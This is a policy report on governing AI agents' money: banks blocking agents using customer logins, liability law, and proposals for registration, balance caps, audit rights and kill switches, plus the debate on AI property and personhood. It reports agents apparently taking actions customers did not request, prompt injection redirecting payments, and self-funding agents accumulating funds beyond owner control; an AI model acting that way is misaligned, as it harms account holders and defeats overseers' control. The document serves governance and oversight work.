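In *Scoop*, a report for the news site Axios on 22 October, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people in the industry who said major banks were detecting unauthorised agents inside customers' accounts, generally because customers had handed over their logins. They said some agents had contacted call centres or seemed to take actions that the customer had not asked for. Bank executives called the situation horrifying.

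The same report said that many banks can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's activity, and an executive at one bank told Mills that it struggles to distinguish an authorised agent from one that has gone rogue. If so, the banks would also struggle to know whether the agents in these cases acted on their own. A customer might have told an agent to call the bank, or given it a vague instruction that it interpreted too freely. Morgan Stanley, which the report named among the banks trying to contain the risk, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms.

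Reuters confirmed through two sources of its own that major banks were blocking agents, but the claim about agents acting independently came only from Axios, as IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Neither report gave the number of accounts affected, and Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed case in either of a customer losing money. A person in the industry told Reuters that banks typically detect and block transactions by agents using customers' logins, according to Mint's *JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo tighten controls*. That is more reassuring than what Axios heard, but banks can't count the agents they fail to detect.

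Only Schwab gave figures. Rick Wurster, who runs the company, put the number of logins it stops from the best-known agents at "tens and twenties" a week, which is very few for a company with millions of clients. He thought people mostly weren't using agents for their finances yet.

### What worries the banks

The main security objection in the National Law Review update is that an agent that logs in with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank keeps no separate record of what the agent did. This is a good objection to shared passwords, but it doesn't apply to the employee-card argument, which assumes that the agent has its own card instead of using the owner's access.

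The update also lists several kinds of fraud that banks expect:

- Criminals may steal the logins that customers have given to an agent's developer.
- They may disguise a malicious bot as a legitimate agent.
- They may plant text that changes what an agent buys or whom it pays, an attack known as prompt injection.
- They may use agents of their own to make fraudulent purchases and refund claims in bulk.

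Payment controls help with some of these risks more than others. A signed record makes it harder to impersonate a customer's agent, and a low spending limit reduces the damage from prompt injection. Neither does much about a stolen password, because the thief can log in to the bank's website without using the agent.

Banks also have a self-interested reason to keep agents out. Ordinary checking accounts pay about 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%, according to figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. A customer with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year and could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. Few people bother to move their money every time rates change, but an agent would. According to one estimate in the National Law Review update, this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

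The security concerns may be sincere. A read-only agent can still tell the customer that she is losing $400 a year and leave her to make the transfer. But several banks are blocking outside agents while building their own, which gives them an interest in making the outside ones sound dangerous.

Sacks and the banks disagree less than they appear to. Both favour connections that a customer can limit and revoke, and both accept read-only access for now. They disagree about how soon an outside agent should be able to move money. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, wants a human to authorise money leaving an account, which would remove much of the convenience of having an agent.

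Federal rules might have settled some of this. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator for household finance, issued a rule that would have made banks share account data with third parties that customers authorise. Bank trade groups sued, a court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The bureau sent a revised proposal for White House review that August. The open issues include who counts as a customer's authorised representative, so the final rule may determine whether an agent's developer can be one.

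### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

In the United States, a customer who shares her login with an agent will usually bear the loss if the agent makes a bad payment. The main federal law for personal bank accounts is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, implemented by Regulation E. If somebody makes a transfer without the customer's authority and she gets no benefit from it, her loss is often limited to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or login within two business days. It can rise to $500 if she takes longer, and further if she ignores her statements for more than 60 days.

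However, this protection does not cover transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave her card or login. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, if she lets a relative withdraw $100 and the relative takes $1,000, she is liable for the full amount unless she had already told the bank that the relative no longer had her permission. An AI agent is not a person, so it is unclear how a court would apply this rule to one. The customer would probably be liable whether the court treated the agent as her tool, and the transfer as her own, or treated the agent's developer as the person to whom she gave access.

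So the banks' new terms are less of a change than they appear. From 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat an agent's requests as if they came directly from the customer, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*. The May version, *Online Access Agreement* (2026), already made customers responsible for all their human delegates' actions, "including those you did not want or intend", except where the law prohibited this. But it also gave each delegate a separate username and password, and let customers restrict some users to viewing the account. A bookkeeper with her own login is much easier to limit and remove than an agent that uses the customer's login.

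Some of the terms go further than the federal rule. Wells Fargo also requires customers to withdraw an agent's access, keep proof of this and show it on request, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*, a Swedish news report on the changes. These requirements may be hard to enforce in full against consumers, because the Act requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised and doesn't let customers sign away their rights under it. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove that she told an agent to stop and it carried on anyway. Under the federal rule, telling only the agent would not protect her, because the rule depends on whether she told the bank.

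Citi's terms are even more doubtful. They reportedly make the customer responsible even if criminals hack the AI tool or it leaks her login. But under Regulation E's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the login by fraud or robbery. If thieves stole a customer's password from an AI company, she could reasonably argue that she gave it to the company and not to them. She would have a weaker case if the thieves had used planted text to trick her agent into paying them, because she had given the agent access and it made the payment. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* notes that Citi's new terms don't apply to the bank's own AI tools.

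This federal protection doesn't cover the tea shop's bank account, because the Act applies only to accounts held for personal or household purposes. Transfers from a business account mostly fall under state commercial law. If the shop and its bank have agreed on a reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order that passes will generally count as the shop's own. An owner who gave her agent everything it needed to pass would therefore have little basis for a claim against the bank.

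### The comparison with Europe

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer bears at most £35 of the loss in the UK, or €50 in the EU, unless she acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with her login. A record showing that somebody used the right password does not necessarily prove that the payer consented.

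A British customer whose agent spent £9,000 on Darjeeling could therefore argue that she never consented to the payment. Her bank would probably reply that the agent consented on her behalf, or that handing over her password was gross negligence. Courts have not settled this question for AI agents, but she has more legal grounds for her claim than an American customer has. The UK rules also protect very small businesses, so the tea shop would be better off in the UK.

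The larger difference is that Europe already licenses companies to make payments from other people's accounts. A bank must generally let a licensed payment company start a payment that the customer has agreed to. If something goes wrong, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the payment company if it was at fault. An agent's developer could obtain such a licence or work through a company that has one, but an agent that only uses the customer's password has no such right of access.

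Fraud against agents exposes another gap. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom criminals trick into sending a domestic bank transfer. Those rules were written for cases where the criminal deceived a person. It is unclear whether they would help somebody whose agent was tricked without her knowledge.

### Money that stays in the account

Banks and card companies built all these controls to guard against fraud and error. The controls limit how much leaves an account but not how much builds up in it. The wallet that reached $60,000 would have passed every check, because fraud systems look for unusual payments, and leaving money in a wallet involves no payment.

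Fireblocks advises customers to keep balances small and describes the balance as a hard ceiling on what an agent can ever spend. But that ceiling rises whenever more money arrives, and the company's guide to controlling agents' spending describes no limit on what a vault may receive. An agent that also sold the shop's tea online and took payment into the same vault would raise its own ceiling with every sale.

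## The view that agents' accounts should be registered, capped and audited

A bank can't cap an agent's balance unless it knows that an agent controls the account. Somebody also has to choose the cap and check that the agent isn't keeping money elsewhere. People who hold this view would therefore have owners register the accounts their agents control, limit what those accounts can hold and pay out, and give an outsider the right to inspect them.

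### Denton's proposal

Peter Denton makes a short version of the case in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, an article on the Bank of England's staff blog. He works in the Bank's payments operations division, but the blog publishes employees' own views, so his proposal isn't Bank policy.

Denton begins with computer chips. Some governments have tried to control advanced AI through the chips needed to train it, because chips are easy to detect, count and withhold, and few companies make them. Chip rules have less effect once a model has been trained, because people can still make it much more capable by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, which AI researchers call "unhobbling". Denton thinks money may be one of the most important of these tools, because of everything else an agent can buy with it.

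Regulating payments has much the same advantages as regulating chips. Amounts are easy to measure, and most payments pass through fairly few banks, card networks and exchanges, which can see and refuse them. Governments already rely on this to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Denton adds that enforcement needn't be perfect, as long as it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

He suggests five measures:

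1. Owners would have to register any wallet that an agent controls.
2. Payment companies would manage more strictly the software connections (APIs) through which agents reach them.
3. Rules would restrict what agents' wallets may pay for, or cap their value or volume.
4. Payment companies would flag unusual transactions by agents and pass them to someone for review.
5. Authorities would have the power, arranged in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations.

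People would keep their freedom over their own finances, which would create a two-tier financial system. Denton calls the approach "reversible unhobbling" because the authorities could widen agents' access if the fears proved overstated and withdraw it if the fears proved justified.

An agent's access is easier to withdraw than a published model, which anyone may have copied, but withdrawing it doesn't undo what the agent has already bought. Withdrawing access also becomes harder as people come to depend on agents. If 50,000 shops use agents to reorder stock, a regulator that cuts them off will leave many shelves empty, and it will have to weigh that when it decides. Relaxing a strict rule is much easier, which is a reason to start with fairly tight limits.

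### Registering an agent

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) that agents need to be registered, as companies are, if they are to act in markets for days at a time without their users. Someone with a claim against a company doesn't have to track down its shareholders, because a public register gives an address for legal papers. If the tea shop's agent ordered 20 kilograms of Assam and then refused delivery, the supplier could look up the agent in a similar register and find out whom to sue.

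Her main idea for enforcement is to require anyone who deals with an agent to check its registration, much as employers already have to confirm that a new employee may work in the country. A tea supplier, for example, would have to confirm that an agent's registration was valid before selling to it. If the government revoked the registration, law-abiding suppliers would stop dealing with the agent, and it would quickly lose most of its economic value.

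The supplier can't do this unless it knows that the buyer is an agent, and an agent that types its owner's card number into a checkout page looks just like its owner. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes technical systems that could help. "Identity binding" confirms who a person or company is and links an agent to them, as a number plate links a car to a driver. An "agent ID" identifies one running copy of an agent, since two copies of the same model may have different users and behave differently. An "agent channel" is a separate entrance to a website or payment service for agents' traffic.

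Agents might use such a channel willingly if it were faster or had looser limits than the human website. Chan and colleagues warned in early 2025 that this incentive could fade as agents got better at using websites built for people. By October 2026, American banks were reporting agents inside customers' ordinary accounts, so some of the chance to attract agents to such a channel has probably passed.

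Hadfield also co-wrote *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, and Denton drew on that paper for his five measures. The agreement among these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

However, official plans have started to appear. On 19 November 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, announced a "Know Your Agent" protocol. According to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, it would let a bank check who an agent is, whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it came from and how reliable it is. The bank would then decide what the agent could do and give it a separate secure channel. Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said that agents with more discretion need stronger controls.

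MAS also plans trials in which agents move companies' money between accounts. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*. This would give the bank an independent check on a careless owner, whereas Fireblocks' wallet rules depend on the owner writing them well.

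India's plan is closer to Denton's first measure. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's instant payment system, UPI, is reportedly working on a registry to verify and monitor agents that pay through UPI. The New Indian Express's *AI agents move closer to UPI payments as India builds authorisation framework* says the system would probably start with small, frequent purchases such as groceries, within limits that users set.

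As the press describes them, both plans are about payments, and neither limits how much an agent may hold. In *Agentic Payments* (2026), the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, likewise expects that ceilings on amounts will restrict agents in practice, much as the terms of a direct debit do. Denton doesn't specify whether his "value caps" would limit payments or holdings.

### What each kind of cap limits

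The difference is easiest to see in an equation. If B(t) is an agent's balance at the start of day t, and r is the return it makes on that balance during the day, then:

B(t+1) = B(t)(1 + r) + earnings − spending

A spending cap limits only what an agent spends. It doesn't affect the agent's earnings or returns, and it doesn't require the agent to spend anything.

Suppose the tea shop's agent also sells tea online. It starts with $1,000, earns $150 a day and may spend up to $100 a day. Leaving investment returns aside, its balance grows by at least $50 a day, so after a year it has at least:

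$1,000 + 365 × ($150 − $100) = $19,250

The agent has kept to its spending cap every day. If it spent nothing, it would have $55,750. Interest of 5% a year would add about $500 to the lower figure.

A stricter spending cap makes the accumulation worse. If the owner cuts the limit to $50 a day, the agent will have at least $37,500 at the end of the year. Raising the limit to $150 would let the agent spend everything it earns but wouldn't make it do so. A cap on earnings would only slow the growth, because an agent that earns $100 a day could still save all of it.

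Only a limit on B itself keeps the balance bounded no matter how long the agent runs. With a balance cap of $3,000, the agent in the example reaches the cap after 40 days. From then on, the bank moves $50 a day to an account that the owner controls and the agent can't touch. At the end of the year, the agent has $3,000 and the owner has received $16,250. Banks already sell businesses "sweep" accounts that do this automatically.

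Returning the surplus to the owner is an important part of the rule. If the bank refused further deposits at $3,000, customers couldn't pay for their tea. If the agent had to get rid of the surplus itself, it might buy things the shop didn't need, much as government departments sometimes spend leftover money at the end of a budget year. An end date for the mandate can also stop the balance from growing, but only if the agent has to return the money on that date.

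The cap also affects how long an agent could keep running without its owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent*, a 2026 paper on agents that support themselves, defines an agent as self-funding once its expected revenue covers the cost of running its model, tools and servers, along with transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper treats this as a distinct level of independence because the owner no longer needs to top up the account. If the agent selling tea spends its full $100 a day on these costs, it has passed that point. A balance of $19,250 would then keep it running for about six months after its income stopped, while $3,000 would last 30 days. The cap doesn't stop the agent from funding itself while it still has income.

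The main kinds of cap work as follows:

| Cap | What it limits | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap per payment | The size of each payment | No order above $500 | Many small payments |
| Spending cap per period | Total spending in a day or month | $100 a day | Unspent money |
| Purpose restriction | What the money can buy | Only tea, from four suppliers | Far too much tea |
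| Balance cap | What one account holds | $3,000, with the surplus returned | Large sums that pass straight through |
| Aggregate cap | The total held in all accounts under common ownership or control | $3,000 across all the shop's agents | Accounts that nobody has linked to the shop |

A balance cap can't replace a spending cap. With a balance cap of $3,000 and no spending cap, an agent could take in and pay out $3,000 every hour. It could also hold its wealth in other forms, such as prepaid computing time or a stock of tea. To be effective, a balance cap would have to count anything the agent could easily resell or use to keep itself running, and someone would have to estimate the value of those assets.

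Designers of payment systems for agents often worry more about agents spending too much than about them accumulating too much. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, sets daily, weekly and monthly spending limits, along with a minimum balance that the agent must leave in its account. The minimum is sensible if the danger is that the agent will run out of money, but it doesn't limit how much the agent can accumulate. The protocol approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it, so a strict limit has no effect where a looser one covers the same purchase. However, a human must authorise any change that widens the agent's permissions.

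### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

An agent may hire or create other agents, usually called sub-agents, to do parts of its job. If the tea agent with a $100 daily limit hires four sub-agents, each with the same limit, the five can spend $500 a day. If each of those four hires four more on the same terms, the 21 agents can spend $2,100 a day.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, set out a rule that prevents this. The budgets an agent hands out must not add up to more than its own, and the same rule applies to every agent further down. They suggest holding back a reserve of 10–15% for coordination and unexpected costs. The tea agent could keep $12 and divide the other $88 in any of three ways:

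- In equal shares, each of the four sub-agents gets $22.
- In proportion to the work, sub-agent j gets (w_j ÷ the sum of all the weights) × $88, where w_j is a weight for how hard its job is. With weights of 4, 2, 1 and 1, the shares are $44, $22, $11 and $11.
- By negotiation, each sub-agent asks for an amount and a coordinator decides, with a maximum so that none can claim too much.

When a sub-agent finishes, its unspent money goes back to the pool. If it has used $10 of its $22, the other agents can spend the remaining $12.

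Ye and Tan tested the rule on tokens, the units of text by which companies charge for language models, rather than on payments. In 50 trials with three agents, the agents' shares never added up to more than the total budget. But one agent used 56,000 tokens against its budget of 40,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor receives the token count only after the model has finished its reply, so it can block the next call but can't interrupt one in progress.

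Payments are easier to control, because the wallet software can check the amount before it signs. *AESP* also counts payments still waiting for a signature. If an agent with a $100 limit tries to make two $60 payments at once, the second fails. A group of sub-agents could share a limit in the same way.

Ye and Tan's rule covers what agents use up but not what they earn. A balance cap would need to count the sub-agents' holdings towards the parent's limit. Otherwise, four sub-agents with caps of $3,000 each could hold $12,000 on top of the parent's $3,000. It would probably be easiest to pay everything the sub-agents earn into one account. The register would also have to record which agent created which. Chan and colleagues suggest that agent IDs could do this, since the login tokens websites use today work for one service at a time and don't link a sub-agent to its creator.

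### An audit right

Ye and Tan report that in late 2025, two agents in an engineering team's research system spent eleven days stuck asking each other for clarification and ran up a bill of $47,000. Someone must have recorded their usage to bill for it, but the team discovered the problem only when the invoice arrived.

Most agents leave plenty of records like these. An audit right gives a named party an enforceable power to inspect them. For the tea shop, it might differ from an ordinary log in these ways:

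| | Ordinary log on the developer's server | Audit right |
|---|---|---|
| Who may inspect | Anyone the developer chooses to let in | The owner at any time, an independent auditor on a schedule, and the regulator if it suspects a breach |
| Which records | Whatever the software happens to save | All accounts and wallets, money in and out, the mandate and every change to it, and a list of sub-agents with their budgets |
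| How often | No set time | A daily automatic report of the balance, a full check every quarter, and another after any breach |
| What follows a refusal | Nothing | After two days the bank blocks payments to new recipients, and after ten days it blocks all payments and returns the balance to the owner |

Setting a cap and an inspection schedule matters more than the exact numbers chosen. How often to inspect an account depends mostly on how quickly money can build up in it. If the agent in the example had no balance cap, it could add at least $1,500 between monthly checks, about $4,600 between quarterly ones and $18,250 between yearly ones.

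Auditors also need records that explain the payments. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that a market needs a way to establish who authorised an agent's action, what mandate limited it, which seller the agent chose and whether that seller delivered, and to reconstruct the event afterwards. A bank statement covers only a little of this. The agent's own explanation of why it bought something may help, but an auditor should trust records from the bank and the supplier more, because the agent can't edit them.

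The audit right does very little without a penalty for refusal. A small fine isn't enough, because an owner who is hiding $60,000 will pay $500 to keep the auditor out. The penalty also shouldn't depend on the cooperation of the agent or its developer, so in the table the bank imposes it. A short delay before the full block allows for innocent explanations, such as a server failure, and lets the shop pay for tea already on its way.

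The auditor might also be useless. Chan and colleagues describe TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies and often didn't check them at all. Research they cite found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than others, presumably because dishonest sites had more to gain from one. The same could happen if agent developers chose and paid their own auditors. One remedy would be to adapt Hadfield's idea of "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses private regulators and checks whether they achieve the results it has set.

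### Cutting an agent off

An audit may turn up a problem that can't wait for a court. Denton's proposal would let the authorities order payment companies to stop serving an agent, and Hadfield's would let them revoke its registration. Chan and colleagues' agent channels would let a service shut out all agents at once while people kept using the website, for example if malicious text were spreading from one agent to the next.

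Denton calls withdrawing financial access a "de facto kill switch", arguing that AI systems can't act on a meaningful scale without access to money. This seems too strong, because an agent whose owner pays for its servers can send a million emails or break into a computer without spending anything. A payment block is most useful when nobody can find the agent's servers and switch them off, or when the agent needs to buy something to do harm.

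Blocking one agent by mistake might make the tea shop miss a delivery, but blocking all of them could interrupt wages, rent and medical supplies on the same afternoon. Yet an authority would want a general block if many agents went wrong together, and the Bundesbank worries that similar agents might behave like a herd. One compromise would be to allow only payments to recipients the owner had approved in advance.

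### What the rules would cost

Caps will sometimes cost the people they protect money. Suppose a wholesaler offers a shop's agent 25% off $4,000 worth of Darjeeling if it pays tonight. The agent has $3,000, enough for the discounted price, but its spending cap is $100 a day. Unless the agent can reach the owner, the shop loses a $1,000 saving. The owner could reduce this problem by approving certain exceptions in advance, but that would give the agent more room for error.

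There is a little experimental evidence on how tight limits affect performance. Ye and Tan had agents attempt 70 programming problems twice, once with a token budget and at most three rounds of revision, and once with no token budget and up to six rounds. Under the tighter limits, the agents used 90% fewer tokens on average and solved 53% of the problems, compared with 60% under the looser ones. The difference in success rates could be due to chance, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real loss.

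Agents that can draw on a shared pool have less need for balances of their own, so capping those balances doesn't have to leave more money idle. *AgentBank* (2026) describes a blockchain-based bank in which owners keep their money in a shared pool and agents spend from it within limits their owners set. Using modelled demand and past data from crypto lending, the paper estimates that this design would need 52–77% less idle money than a separate wallet for each agent. But the pool is a more attractive target for thieves than any single wallet, and the owners would have to trust whoever runs it.

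A fixed balance cap makes little sense for an agent that manages a $5 million fund. The investor could leave the fund with a custodian, a company that looks after assets for others. The custodian would carry out the agent's trades but send withdrawals only to the investor. The cap would apply to the account the agent uses to pay its own costs.

Xu's more basic objection is that agents without financial autonomy remain dependent on human sponsors. They can't pay for their own upkeep or hire other agents whenever they see a use for them. Supporters of caps intend the rule to keep agents dependent. The disagreement is about whether self-supporting agents are desirable, so better engineering won't settle it.

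The second major drawback is surveillance. An agent's purchases can reveal its owner's illnesses, politics and debts. Banks already see many of these, but an agent ID could link purchases across several banks and shops. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records would show criminals which agents were worth attacking and which websites to plant malicious text on. They also worry that a loss of anonymity could put people in danger and discourage whistleblowers.

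Supporters of registration reply that linking an agent to a person doesn't require making the person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for a legal claim, much as internet providers identify subscribers in criminal investigations. Sometimes it might be enough to confirm that some real person is responsible. Hadfield wants a public register for agents, but the public entry could contain only an address for legal papers, and the purchase records could stay private.

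It is harder to protect people who don't use agents. A bank with special rules for agents has to decide which of its customers are people. Chan and colleagues mention possible extra scrutiny for any visitor who acts faster than a human normally would. Some of those visitors will be people who type quickly or use software because of a disability. Denton wants to preserve human customers' freedom, but his two-tier system may require them to prove they are human.

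Finally, any cap will involve guesswork. The $3,000 in the example covers 30 days of spending, and there is no evidence that 30 days is better than 10 or 90. *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely* (Tao, 2025) recommends limits on AI systems' access to resources as one of its basic controls, but also points out that both too much and too little risk control are mistakes.

One reasonable way to set a cap is to start from the job the agent has been given. If a shop pays its suppliers every two weeks, its agent needs enough money for two weeks and a margin for higher prices. For a national rule, the government could follow Hadfield's proposal for registering advanced AI models, under which developers first provide information and officials leave the detailed rules until they know more. Owners would register their agents and report balances for a year before the government set a general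 cap. This would produce a better cap, but agents would go uncapped in the meantime.

A cap that is too low is also easier to correct than one that is too high. Owners will complain about a low cap within days, because their agents will keep asking for permission, but nobody will complain about a high one until an agent has done something harmful with the money. This is a good argument for starting with a low cap and letting owners apply for a higher one.

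### Who could impose the rules

The tea shop's owner can cap her own agent's account without a new law if her bank allows it. A bank can also require registration and a cap before it opens an account for an agent. But voluntary rules do little to stop an owner who wants her agent to accumulate money in secret, because she can choose a bank that doesn't require either.

A payment network can do more, because its rules bind every bank that uses it. India's registry would work this way, and Visa, Mastercard and Ant International are developing a common system for identifying agents, according to The New Indian Express. Hadfield doubts that private systems are enough. She argues that they can govern only their own members, and that a stranger harmed by an agent needs a public register to find out who is responsible.

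Financial regulators can set conditions for the companies they license, and the existing duty to identify customers could probably include asking whether an agent controls an account. A compulsory balance cap goes further because it restricts how the owner may use money that legally belongs to her. In most countries, a regulator would probably want clear authority in legislation before imposing one. The restriction is much milder if any money above the cap goes into her other account, since she keeps all of it and can spend it herself.

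Denton would divide the work. A central bank might hold the emergency powers where financial stability is at risk, consumer regulators might run the register, and industry standards might cover the software connections. He also suggests a new authority could do all of it. Dividing the powers uses existing expertise, but if an agent sells tea, trades crypto and hires sub-agents, three regulators could each see only part of its balance.

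In the United States, even the first step is at an early stage. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (June 2026) reported that the senator was preparing legislation on agents. In Europe, the Bundesbank finds that the technology for agents' payments is becoming concentrated in a few protocols and platforms, and that Europe depends on foreign providers. Concentration makes Denton's proposal workable, but the companies best placed to block an agent's payments for a European regulator may be American.

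## The view that AI systems should own nothing

Proposals for registers and caps assume that the money in an agent's account belongs to a person or company. Other people want the law to guarantee this by barring AI systems from owning anything. Most of them would still let an agent handle money for someone else, so the tea shop's agent could keep ordering Assam.

### A tip for the coffee robot

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want), argues for a ban on AI ownership. His argument is unusual because it assumes that the AI is good. He imagines somebody giving a tip to a robot that fetches coffee in an office and wants only to do as much good for humanity as it can.

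The robot might buy a coffee for a tired homeless man it often passes. But because it knows that its understanding of human values is imperfect, it would be more likely to give the money to a charity run by the smartest and best-informed AI systems, which would spend it on whatever helped people most. Other robots of the same kind would presumably do the same.

Money is the power to direct resources, and governments already collect it from many people to spend for the common good. Dearnaley concludes that paying such a robot would amount to a voluntary tax to a parallel world government run by AI. If its members were wiser than human officials, people might want to hand them much of the work of government, but people should first be very sure of the AI systems' values and competence. Until then, he would let AI systems manage money only for human owners and in their interests.

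If ten million robots each received $5 a day and gave it all to one fund, the fund would take in about $18 billion a year, more than many national governments spend.

Calling the fund a "government" is too strong, since it couldn't pass laws or force anyone to pay. Large human charities also spend billions on what they think is good for the world. The fund would differ from them mainly in how closely its donors agreed, especially if most of them were copies of one model. Today's agents may not behave like this, and one trained to serve the tea shop's owner would probably give her the tip. But anyone who doubts that AI systems will be as virtuous as the coffee robot has more reason to support the ban.

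### The campaign against AI personhood

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, opposes any legal personhood for AI. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) sets out its case. Brakel's main practical worry is that companies would use AI persons to escape blame. A tea importer, for example, could set up an AI entity to sell untested herbal remedies. If customers fell ill, they could sue the AI for only the few thousand dollars it owned, while the importer kept its own money.

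Brakel also argues that AI systems differ from every earlier kind of legal person because they can be copied. A million near-identical copies would make "one person, one vote" meaningless, and AI systems with a right to free speech could flood public debate at almost no cost.

These objections are stronger against letting AI systems vote than against letting them own property. Brakel distinguishes the "thin" personhood that companies have from "thick" personhood, which adds political rights. Someone who wants AI systems to have bank accounts but no vote could accept much of what he says about copies.

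However, thin personhood may give AI systems more political power than Brakel suggests. He treats free speech as part of thick personhood, but American companies already have some free speech rights. *If AI Systems Can Be “Persons,” What Rights Should They Have?* (Scherer, 2016) cites the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision, which protects companies' political spending. An AI with a company's rights might claim the same protection.

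Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, go further and argue that giving AI systems almost any right begins a progression towards a "rights monster" that disempowers humans. They want human control over every AI system, a register, and decisions that people can read in court. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper isn't an independent source.

A slippery-slope argument needs a reason to expect one step to lead to the next. Property provides one, because an owner can pay lawyers and lobbyists to seek further rights. The law treats both companies and ships as persons for some purposes, but only companies have gained political rights over time. Ships are a weaker precedent for AI agents, though, because they have no goals and can't hire lobbyists.

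The campaign has supporters who otherwise agree on little. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) opposes AI personhood from the socialist left, as an extension of the corporate personhood that helps the rich avoid accountability. The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (2026) favors treating AI as a tool under ordinary product-liability law. According to Brakel, Pope Leo XIV has also insisted that the people who design and deploy AI remain accountable for it.

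Voters seem to agree. In the June 2026 Voters' Voice Poll, by The Center Square and the polling company Noble Predictive Insights, 77% of registered voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and only 11% said advanced AI systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Brakel cites both figures as evidence against personhood. But "legal rights or personhood" covers everything from having a bank account to voting, so the poll is a poor guide to what people think about property alone.

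### What the state laws forbid

AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 American states where legislators have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. Four of those states have enacted them.

Idaho was the first state to deny personhood to AI. Its governor signed *ID H0720* (LegiScan, 2022) in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and AI was hardly the main concern. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) recounts how Representative Tammy Nichols warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. A single sentence of the law denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements".

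The Utah Legislature (2024) went further by barring any governmental entity, including a court, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The law defines personhood to include the rights and obligations of persons other than individuals, so it also rules out company-style status. In January 2025, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, challenged the law as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). AI Frontiers still listed the law among the enacted bans in September 2026.

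North Dakota and Tennessee merely exclude AI from the definition of "person" in their state codes. Liebman points out that North Dakota's definition doesn't prohibit anyone from granting personhood to AI. The original bill would have prohibited it, and would have denied personhood to corporations too. The distinction probably matters little for property, because a law that lets "persons" own something doesn't give that right to an AI.

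Tennessee's law is the newest of the four. The state's House voted 93 to 2 for it, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 849* (2025). The sponsors argued for it partly by citing the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives, according to the Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), but the law's definition doesn't mention holding office in a company.

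| State and measure | Status in late 2026 | Property and accounts | Company office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, HB 720 | In force since July 2022 | Not named; denies AI personhood | Not named |
| North Dakota, HB 1361 | Enacted in 2023 | Not named; AI is not a "person" | Not named |
| Utah, HB 249 | In force since May 2024 | Not named; denies AI the rights of individuals and companies | Not named |
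| Tennessee, HB 849 / SB 837 | Enacted in April 2026 | Not named; AI is not a "person" | Not named |
| Ohio, HB 469 | Not enacted; last committee hearing in November 2025 | Forbids both, including digital assets | Forbids officer, director or manager |
| Missouri, Senate bill | Not enacted; committee hearing in March 2026 | Forbids owning property | Forbids manager or director |
| Wisconsin, AB 959 | Not enacted | Forbids owning property | Forbids it |
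| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Passed the House, stalled in the Senate | Would deny AI personhood | Not named in reports |

The bills that deal with property most directly have not become law. The most detailed is the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*. It would bar an AI from legally owning any property, including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. Whatever an AI produced or managed would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Any appointment of an AI as a company's officer, director or manager would be void. The AI's owner or user would be responsible for any harm it caused, and the AI itself could not be held liable.

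House Bill 469 had three committee hearings in the Ohio House of Representatives in the autumn of 2025. The technology industry group TechNet opposed the bill, while the Alliance for Secure AI supported it. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the legislative session ends this December.

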